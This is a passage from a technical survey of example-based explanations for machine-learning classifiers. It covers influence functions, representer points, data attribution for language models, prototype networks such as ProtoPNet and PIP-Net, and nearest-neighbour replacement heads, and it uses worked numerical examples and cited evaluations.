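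"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two classifiers of dogs and fish that both recognised the same image of a clownfish. One was a support vector machine working on pixels, which behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule. Training images far from the clownfish had almost no influence on the prediction, while nearby fish mostly helped it and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. The other was a deep network in which only the last layer was trained on these animals. Some of its most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the clownfish. A dog can help by moving the boundary between the classes, but a doctor shown a benign mole as the reason for a melanoma diagnosis would probably think the system had broken.

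Influence is easier to use for finding faults in training data. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. They had removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed this, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

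### What the estimates measure in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the weights with the lowest average loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and developers often stop training early. Common network components also have kinks where the second derivative does not exist.

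The Hessian can also be very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Koh and Liang avoided storing or inverting it by approximating the product of its inverse and the one gradient they needed. Where the loss was not bowl-shaped, they added a constant, called damping, to the curvature. On a small image network with 2,616 weights, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes. But they measured those changes by continuing training from the trained weights rather than retraining from scratch.

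Later tests were less favourable. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, the network in the dermatology example. Accuracy also varied with the test case and the details of training.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Two are ordinary approximation errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from handling the Hessian approximately. These turned out to be small. The other three arise because the formula describes something other than retraining:

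- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, whereas the formula describes a small movement from the existing one.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes a case.

Bae and colleagues defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of increasing the loss on one case while keeping the model's weights, and its predictions on the other training cases, close to their original values. They removed 20 random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives.

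| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, most of the correlations in the first two columns are hard to distinguish from zero, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled cases. The estimates do not support the caption "without this lesion, the classifier would have answered differently" if "the classifier" means one retrained from scratch.

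Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to the randomness of training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three popular estimators give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. In one example, the same case received a high score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later. To account for this randomness, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a change in the distribution of outputs across repeated training runs. It also shows that influence functions follow from this definition without assuming convexity, so they are better justified for deep networks than they were in 2017.

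Another approach is to study a single training run. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, then compute the influence function exactly by working back through the run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of how the test loss will change as nearly perfect. However, explaining each of the model's predictions requires a separate pass back through the whole run, and the paper's new methods aim to reduce this computation. The calculation also requires training to be smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. A hospital that buys a finished classifier without a record of its training cannot use this method.

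Even exact scores for single cases would miss what happened with lesion G, where neither copy had any influence alone but together they determined the answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists such group effects and sensitivity to the randomness of retraining among the reasons influence functions may work poorly for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also finds that redundancy in the training text makes attribution less accurate. Many researchers now test estimators on groups. As *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains, they retrain on many random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the outcomes, because thousands of leave-one-out runs would take too much compute.

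By late 2026, researchers can accurately calculate influence for one specified training run, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Estimates that need less computation still poorly predict the results of retraining from scratch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should define the quantity they want before judging an estimate of it.

### Representer points

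Representer points avoid retraining by rewriting a trained head's score as a sum over the training cases. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this is possible if training includes an L2 penalty on the last layer and has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the layer's squared weights to the average loss.

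The proof is short. Let $w$ be the head's weights for one class, $z_i$ the embedding of training case $i$ and $s_i = w \cdot z_i$ its class score. At a stationary point, the pull of the training cases exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}\,z_i + 2\lambda w = 0.$$

Solving for $w$ and multiplying by the embedding $z$ of a new case gives its class score:

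$$w \cdot z = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(z_i \cdot z), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}.$$

Each term combines how strongly a training case influenced the classification head with how similar its embedding is to that of the new case. Positive terms raise the class score and negative terms lower it.

With a penalty of $\lambda = 1.25$, unrealistically strong but convenient, the best weight for the four toy lesions falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The test lesion at $x = 1$ then scores 0.25, which is the sum of these contributions:

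| Training lesion | $\alpha_i$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (benign) | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 2 (malignant) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 (malignant) | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 (malignant) | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The sum is exact only when it includes every case. A screen with room for two lesions would show lesions 3 and 4, which account for 0.20 of the 0.25. Adding lesion 2 brings the total to 0.275, which exceeds the actual score because the list still omits the lesion that lowers it. In an archive of 16,691 photographs, the omitted terms could easily outweigh the few on the screen. Crabbé and colleagues used such a partial sum when they got poor results from this method.

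A contribution also differs from a leave-one-out effect. Lesions 3 and 4 are duplicates, and each contributes 0.10. If a developer deletes lesion 4 and refits the head, the score falls only from 0.25 to about 0.22, because the contributions of the remaining malignant lesions grow.

The formula describes the head and treats the embeddings as fixed. The training cases also shaped the encoder, perhaps far more than they shaped the head, but the sum doesn't include that influence. Madsen and colleagues note this limitation and add that the method could count as intrinsic because it requires a particular kind of last layer. The method is post hoc by the deletion test, because the finished classifier stores $w$ and not the cases.

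For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the head with it added, training the new head to reproduce the original outputs. On a set of everyday photographs, the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The decomposition is exact for the refitted head but only approximate for the original one. After seven seconds of refitting, scoring all the training images for one test image took a tenth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for influence functions.

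The negative contributions can expose problems that a list of similar cases would not. One network mistook 12 of 181 test photographs of antelopes for deer. For all 12, the training images that did most to lower the antelope score included the same four pictures. Each showed antelopes beside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labelled only as the other animal. The network had apparently learnt from these pictures to disregard small antelopes. A developer can correct this by relabelling them.

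### Influential cases are often poor illustrations

Hanawa and colleagues also tested influence functions in the experiments where the cosine of gradients did better than distances between embeddings. Influence functions passed the test with random weights but did badly on the two tests of whether the top-ranked training case belongs to a suitable class.

| Measure | Same class as prediction | Same original class |
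|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Relative influence | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

For comparison, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the expected score of a random choice as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for ten classes.

Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training cases with very large gradients ranked highest for many different test cases, whatever their class. Suppose a test case has the gradient (1, 0), and two training cases have the gradients (1, 0.2) and (3, 10). The dot product ranks the second training case higher, by 3 to 1, although its gradient points in a very different direction. The cosine ignores length and ranks the first higher, by 0.98 to 0.29. Relative influence applies the same correction to influence functions, which explains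 why it does so much better than they do.

Low scores on these plausibility tests don't show that the influence estimates were wrong, because an outlier can affect many predictions and a training image of a dog can help a network recognise a fish. A developer who wants to know what shaped the model may lose useful information by dividing out the length of the gradients, since a case with a large gradient can affect the model more.

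### Choosing a few documents for a language model

Language models learn from far more documents than anyone can read, so an explanation has to select a handful. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes a way to score such a selection as a set, without retraining the model. Ranking documents individually does not reveal that the most influential ones are often outliers or near-copies of one another.

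Their selection relevance score measures how well the gradients of the selected documents, $g_1, \dots, g_k$, can rebuild the gradient $g$ of the output to be explained. As in SimplEx, the weights $t_i$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The score compares the size of the original gradients with the size of the error, averaged over the test cases and expressed in decibels:

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \sum_i t_i g_i \rVert^2}.$$

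A score of 0 decibels means the selection does no better than a gradient of all zeros, and each 10-decibel increase means the squared error is a tenth as large.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, on a collection of instructions and answers. For 1,000 test cases, they ranked about 86,600 training documents in three ways. DataInf, which approximates influence functions, and LESS, which measures the similarity of gradients, both use gradients. BM25 is a standard search method based on shared words. They also tried a selection rule that balances a document's rank against how well the whole set covers the other highly ranked documents. The table gives the scores for sets of ten.

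| Selection | The two gradient rankings | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| High rank balanced with coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The documents with the highest estimated influence did far worse than a random selection, with a squared error nearly 200 times the original. Schoenegger and Roth point out that influential documents don't have to resemble the test case, and that removing the least influential ones is least likely to change the original prediction.

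The requirement that the weights add up to 1 may explain part of the gap. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and the selection is a single document with the gradient (10, 0). The document's gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient, but its weight has to be 1, so the squared error is 81 and the score is −19. A document with the gradient (0, 0.1) has nothing in common with the test case but scores almost 0. Very low scores can therefore come from gradients that are too large as well as from irrelevant documents, and scores near 0 for the least influential documents are little evidence that those documents are relevant.

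To check the score against the models' behaviour, the researchers trained each model for one further step on a selection and measured whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random documents did. The correlation between this effect and the relevance score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0. High scores are therefore somewhat informative about the effect of training, but differences among low scores tell us very little. Schoenegger and Roth describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They also cannot rule out that the documents with many shared words, which scored best, had little or no influence during the original training.

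The same caution applies to OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo language models. It searches the models' training text for passages that match an output word for word and shows the documents that contain them. Its developers warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. A match does establish that the wording was in the training data, which is useful to someone who suspects the model of copying. But if a sentence appears in a thousand documents, deleting the one shown would probably change the model no more than deleting one copy of lesion G.

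## Models that compute their predictions from examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier computes its answer from stored cases, so researchers don't have to estimate afterwards which training cases influenced it, as they do with some neural networks. However, it has to search all its stored cases for every prediction. Prototype networks keep only a small set of examples, called prototypes, and compute each prediction from how closely the new input resembles them.

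### Prototypes of whole images

Oscar Li and colleagues built an early deep network of this kind in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. It recognises handwritten digits. The encoder compresses an image of 784 pixels into an embedding $z$ of 40 numbers, and each of the network's 15 prototypes is another list of 40 numbers. The network measures the squared straight-line distance from $z$ to every prototype $p_j$, then computes a score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum of those distances:

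$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{15} W_{kj}\,\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the inputs to the sum are distances, a prototype supports a class through a strongly negative weight. The prototype that looks like a 1 has a weight of −24.16 for the class "1", so an image's score for "1" falls steeply as its distance from that prototype grows. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others. This makes the network a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 1$ whose stored cases are the prototypes.

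An embedding of 40 numbers is hard for a person to interpret, so Li and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn embeddings back into pictures. They added two penalties to the training loss to make the decoded prototypes look like digits. One grows with each prototype's distance from the nearest training case, and the other with each training case's distance from the nearest prototype. When they removed both penalties in an experiment with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

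The digit network was 99.22% accurate on 10,000 test images, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. For one image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all looked like 6s, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

A decoded picture does not always show which class its prototype supports. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights support "7" (−4.82) and "8" (−4.14) more strongly than "2" (−2.69). A user who saw that picture beside the answer "7" would need the weights to make sense of it.

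### ProtoPNet

Li's decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) removed the need for a decoder by making every prototype identical to the embedding of a patch from a training photograph. Their network, ProtoPNet, also compares parts of images instead of whole images, so a bird's head can match one training photograph and its wing another. Most later prototype networks are variations on ProtoPNet.

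The main test was CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each region.
2. The network compares each of the 49 embeddings with each prototype.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found in any region. This number is the prototype's activation.
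4. The head multiplies the activations by its weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

If $d$ is the distance between a region's embedding and a prototype, their similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 4.6 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.7 at a distance of 1, so only very close matches count for much. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head had a similarity of 3.954. The best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, had a similarity of 1.447.

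Training has three stages. In the first, the developers train the encoder and the prototypes but keep the head's weights fixed. The weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species, and −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss includes a cluster cost, which pulls at least one region of each training photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and a separation cost, which pushes the photograph's regions away from prototypes of the wrong species.

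The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto a real training patch. If $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains the embeddings of all regions in all training photographs of the prototype's species, the update is

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert.$$

The third stage trains only the head, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on negative reasoning, in which it classifies a bird as one species because the bird does not look like another.

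Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem requires a gap of at least 13.9, which is more than a perfect match with a single prototype contributes in the example above, so it covers only fairly confident predictions.

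The developers show the user what matched by enlarging the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest 5% of values. They do the same for the training photograph that supplied the prototype. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the display paired the bird's head with a prototypical head (similarity 6.499) and its wing with a prototypical wing (4.392).

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks built on the same six encoders. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two encoders and less accurate with four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best results of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes behind each prediction.

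### What the full list guarantees

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, gives three reasons why researchers call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its head is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design ensures the first two, but the third has to be checked for each trained network.

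The first two are enough for a real guarantee. If $a_j$ is the activation of prototype $j$ and $W_{kj}$ its weight for class $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_j W_{kj}\,a_j.$$

ProtoPNet's full list of activations and weights determines the class, so anyone who has the list can recompute the prediction. Retrieved neighbours don't determine the prediction of a network with an ordinary head, so two photographs with the same neighbours may receive different predictions. ProtoPNet also passes the deletion test for an intrinsic explanation, because without the prototypes its head has nothing to add up.

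For the 200 bird species, however, the full list has 2,000 activations and 400,000 weights, even if most weights are close to zero. A screen can show only a few of these, typically those for the ten prototypes with the highest activations.

Soria and colleagues use two penguins to show what can go wrong. Their example network has five prototypes and divides each photograph into four regions. The table gives the similarities for the first photograph and the weights in the network's head.

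| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Region 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Region 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Region 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| **Activation (highest)** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight for "emperor" | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for "royal" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The score for "emperor" is $10 + 30 + 7 = 47$, and the score for "royal" is $5 + 80 + 30 = 115$, so the network predicts "royal". If the screen has room for only one prototype, it shows the royal beak, which seems a sensible reason for the prediction.

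A second photograph has the activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Its score for "royal" is again 115, but its score for "emperor" is $60 + 70 + 7 = 137$, so the network predicts "emperor". The top prototype is still the royal beak, with the same activation of 8. The user sees identical explanations for different predictions, because the display leaves out the two activations that changed.

### How many prototypes a sufficient explanation needs

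Soria and colleagues therefore ask how long the list must be to guarantee the prediction. They borrow from formal logic the idea of an abductive explanation, which here is a set of facts about the activations such that every input that satisfies them receives the same prediction. This form of sufficiency allows no exceptions, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues treat sufficiency as a probability.

The simplest of their methods adds prototypes to the list from the highest activation to the lowest. Each unlisted activation must then lie between zero and the lowest activation on the list. After each addition, the method gives the unlisted prototypes the activations in that range that would do most to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the list is sufficient.

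For the first penguin, the royal beak alone is not sufficient. The three prototypes that favour "emperor" could all have activations of 8 and the royal crest could have 0, which would give "emperor" 216 and "royal" 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, which has an activation of 3, limits the other three prototypes to at most 3. The worst case is then 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch counts against "royal", but it belongs in the explanation because it shows that the remaining evidence is weak.

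The list for the second penguin needs four of the five prototypes. The royal crest has the largest weight in the network, and without its activation of 2, the list would not rule out an activation high enough to change the answer to "royal".

Real networks need much longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, five of which appear here.

| Images | Average prototypes needed | When the prediction is correct | When it is wrong |
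|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | no cases |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the digits need fewer than ten prototypes on average. For one bird photograph, 239 pairs of patches are too many for a person to realistically check, and Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are probably not interpretable to people. A long list may still be a useful warning that a prediction is wrong, because wrong predictions on Stanford Cars needed more than eleven times as many prototypes as correct ones.

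These averages probably overstate how much a user needs to know. The method accounts for every combination of activations within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. Soria and colleagues tried to rule some of these out with geometry, since a region very close to one prototype cannot also be close to a second prototype far from the first. This version lists pairs of regions and prototypes. It needed about six pairs for the digits, 671 for correctly classified birds, and all 98,000 for misclassified birds.

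*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to other kinds of prototype network. The table gives the average number of prototypes the simplest method needed for birds.

| Network | Accuracy | Average prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |

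PIP-Net needs the fewest prototypes because its head has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, and none of its activations can exceed 1. Unlisted prototypes can therefore do little to change the answer. A different design can shorten the list by a factor of about 17 with little loss of accuracy. But PIP-Net's average of 18 prototypes is still more than the usual ten, and the standard deviation of 38 means some photographs need far more. On a collection of flower photographs, PIP-Net's shortest explanations averaged 103 prototypes.

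### Similar to the network, or similar to a person

Even a complete list shows only how close the embeddings are. The phrase "this looks like that" also suggests that people would see a resemblance between the two patches, but ProtoPNet's encoder is the same kind of opaque network that an ordinary classifier uses, so close embeddings don't guarantee one. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if two patches have similar embeddings exactly when they look similar to a person.

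They tested this with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves traces that people barely notice. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed the training photographs of only those species. Then they took test photographs of the same species that the network classified correctly when compressed. For each one, they measured the compressed photograph's similarity to its most activated prototype, then measured it again on the uncompressed original.

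The similarity dropped sharply and accuracy also fell, although the two versions looked almost the same to a person. The network had evidently learnt to use compression as a sign of certain species, but its display still paired one bird's head with another and did not show that compression mattered. In a hospital, traces of one clinic's camera could mislead a prototype network just as the rulers misled the toy classifier.

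A network can also give the right answer when its match to a prototype is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found that image changes too small for people to see could make the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. The network still named the right species, so checking its answers would not have revealed the mismatch.

Compressing the images of exactly half the species is artificial, and much of the evidence is individual examples. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they found that more varied training images made the networks more robust, though less accurate. Still, their experiment shows that a similarity score can be a step in the model's computation and mislead anyone who guesses the reason for the score.

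Photographs may even make it harder to guess which features a network uses. When Li and colleagues trained their earlier network to recognise the angle of a car, all the decoded prototypes had the same average colour, which suggested that the network did not use colour. A patch from a real photograph would not provide this clue, because it has a colour whether or not the network responds to colour.

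### Whether the highlighted patch produced the score

The box on a ProtoPNet display relies on the assumption that each cell of the 7 × 7 grid describes the part of the photograph beneath it. Deep encoders combine information from a wide area before producing the grid, so the cell over a bird's head may also contain information about its wing or the branch behind it. The box shows which cell matched the prototype, but the pixels responsible for the match may lie outside it.

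One way to check whether the box contains all the relevant pixels is to add noise to everything outside it. If it does contain them, the prototype's activation should hardly change. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied this test to three kinds of prototype network. They traced each similarity score back through the network to the pixels, which is a more careful method than enlarging the grid. The results were still mixed, and ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider areas than the highlighted ones.

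The problem is likely to be worse in vision transformers, a newer kind of encoder that divides a photograph into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much of the evidence that these models attribute to a region comes from somewhere else. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence reported for region $n$ of photograph $x$. They made one copy, $x_n$, with everything except region $n$ removed, and another, $x_{-n}$, with only region $n$ removed, and computed

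$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_n) - e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}.$$

Suppose a model attributes 6 points to a bird's head and 4 to its wing. If each part gets only 3 points when it appears alone, the scores drop by 3 and 1, so the conflation is $(3 + 1)/10$, or 40%. If the head's position still gets 5 points after the head is removed, and the wing's position still gets 3 after the wing is removed, the retained evidence is $(5 + 3)/10$, or 80%.

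Tomczyk and colleagues tested a version of ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder on 200 bird photographs. The model's conflation was 49%, and it retained 84% of the evidence after they replaced the region with a plain average colour. The original ProtoPNet uses an older kind of encoder, so these figures do not directly apply to it. Across five part-based transformer models and three ways of removing a region, retained evidence ranged from 62% to 108%.

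Some of the retained evidence may be a baseline score that the model would give to any blank patch. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that these models use information from outside each region. When the researchers made the transformer version of ProtoPNet encode each region without the rest of the photograph, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and retraining its last layers under the same restriction raised it only to 54.3%. Another model, PDiscoFormer, fell from 88.8% to 55.9% but recovered to 85.1% with retraining, so some designs can be accurate without most of the outside information.

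### Better-designed prototype networks

Supporters of prototype networks can reply that many of these faults are specific to ProtoPNet. The evaluation by Schlinge and colleagues is a fair test of this claim because it compares ProtoPNet with two successors on the same four image collections.

ProtoPool allows classes to share prototypes, so it needed only 205 for the birds. It also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole photograph from its highest similarity, which lowers the score of a prototype that matches the background everywhere. PIP-Net treats each of the encoder's 2,048 outputs as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors. It applies a softmax across the prototypes in each region, so a higher score for one lowers the scores of the others. During training, it processes two altered versions of the same picture, and the loss is lower when it assigns corresponding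 regions to the same prototype. This discourages reliance on details such as brightness.

| Network | Accuracy on birds | Active prototypes per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 68 | 0 |

Schlinge and colleagues counted a prototype as active if its similarity was more than a tenth of the highest similarity for that photograph. PIP-Net did best overall, with the highest accuracy on all four collections and the prototypes that changed least when the researchers altered the colours, added noise and compressed the images. This partly answers the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found. PIP-Net does not always have the fewest active prototypes, though. On a simpler collection with ten kinds of animal, it had about 71 per photograph, compared with 3 for ProtoPool.

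None of the three networks reliably tied each prototype to one part of a bird. A prototype might cover the head in one photograph and the wing in another. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess from a single photograph what a prototype stood for, but the guess tended to fail when they checked it against the nearest training image. Chen and colleagues had proposed a procedure for deleting prototypes that respond to the background, but it did not remove them consistently in the new evaluation.

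The evaluation used the same settings for every network where possible, which put all three at a disadvantage. Their accuracy on birds and cars was roughly 5 to 10 points below the published results, and PIP-Net used a 7 × 7 grid instead of its original 28 × 28. Better training might produce more consistent prototypes, but a hospital that trains its own network may not match the published results either.

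PIP-Net also lacks ProtoPNet's direct link between prototypes and training examples. Each ProtoPNet prototype is the embedding of a particular training patch, so the image shown to users corresponds to a vector that the network uses. PIP-Net stores no such patch, so its developers have to search for training images that illustrate each prototype. Those images are a post hoc explanation, even though the prototype activations are intrinsic.

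### Encoding each part separately

In November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues presented IsoPartFormer, a model designed to prevent evidence from one part of an object from affecting the score for another. It divides the object in a photograph into six parts, which it learns to find without labels, and passes each part through the transformer without the other patches. The score for a bird's head therefore depends only on the pixels of the head.

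Some species differ mainly in how their features combine, so the model also computes a term for each pair of parts, using only the pixels of those two. It compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class. The score for class $c$ is the exact sum

$$z_c = \sum_{k} z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{u < v} z_c^{(uv)},$$

which has up to six terms for parts and 15 for pairs.

An exact sum does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the photograph, because any linear head computes one, even if its inputs mix information from everywhere in the image. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore removed parts from 200 bird photographs and checked whether the effect on the prediction matched the contribution the model had reported. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, and no competing model scored above 0.34.

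They also swapped parts between photographs, for example by giving one bird the head of another species. If the term for a swapped part also depended on the rest of the body, it would still tend to favour the original species. On the collections of closely related classes, it favoured the original species in at most 0.5% of cases and the species that supplied the part in 57% to 80%. The terms for the other parts hardly changed.

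Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly. IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full exchange of information between patches. The best competitor reached 89.2% with a smaller encoder, and IsoPartFormer reached 90.7% with an encoder of that size.

The model largely fixes the problem with the highlighted patch, but it finds the parts using features computed from a wider view of the photograph, so the surroundings may still affect which pixels count as the head. It also makes a complete display more practical, since 21 terms fit on a screen. However, those terms give the score for only one class, and fully explaining why that class scored higher than the 199 others would take 4,200 terms. The display instead shows how much each term contributed to the lead over the next three classes.

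Isolating a part does not explain what the encoder responds to within it. Two heads could match because of beak shape, feather colour or compression artefacts, and the score would not distinguish between them.

Examples play a smaller role in IsoPartFormer than in ProtoPNet. IsoPartFormer learns its prototypes as lists of numbers and never moves them onto real training patches. The display shows each part beside similar parts from training photographs, but the model would compute the same 21 terms if those examples were deleted. By the deletion test, the contributions of the parts are an intrinsic explanation, and the examples shown beside them are a post hoc one.

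## Replacing a trained classifier's last layer with an example-based one

A developer can turn retrieved neighbours into an intrinsic explanation by keeping the trained encoder and replacing the head with a majority vote among the neighbours. In the five-lesion example, the query's three nearest cases are A and B, both benign, and C, which is malignant. The vote gives "benign" by two to one, whereas the old head outputs "malignant".

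The screen shows A, B and C whether the answer comes from the head or the vote. By the deletion test, they are a post hoc explanation of the head's answer but an intrinsic explanation of the vote. The doctor cannot tell from the pictures alone which kind of explanation is on the screen.

Replacing the layer requires no further training, and the prediction then depends directly on the stored diagnoses. If a pathologist re-examines lesion A and corrects its label to "malignant", the vote changes to "malignant" at once. The original layer would stay the same until someone retrained it.

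### Voting in every layer or in one

An early version for deep networks came from Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. They run the training images through a finished network and store the output of every layer, not only the last. For a new image $x$, they find the 75 nearest training images in each layer by cosine similarity. For each candidate class $j$, they then count the neighbours that carry a different label:

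$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ holds the labels of the neighbours in layer $\lambda$. The class with the fewest dissenting neighbours wins, so apart from ties the prediction is a vote pooled over all layers.

The same count also measures how well the training data support the answer. Papernot and McDaniel set aside some labelled images and, for each one, count the neighbours whose labels differ from its true label. The credibility of a prediction is the share of these images that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours as the query. Suppose ten lesion images are set aside, of which six have no disagreeing neighbours, three have one and one has two. The query has one neighbour that disagrees with "benign", and four of the ten images have at least one, so "benign" has a credibility of 0.4. Two neighbours disagree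 with "malignant", so its credibility would be 0.1.

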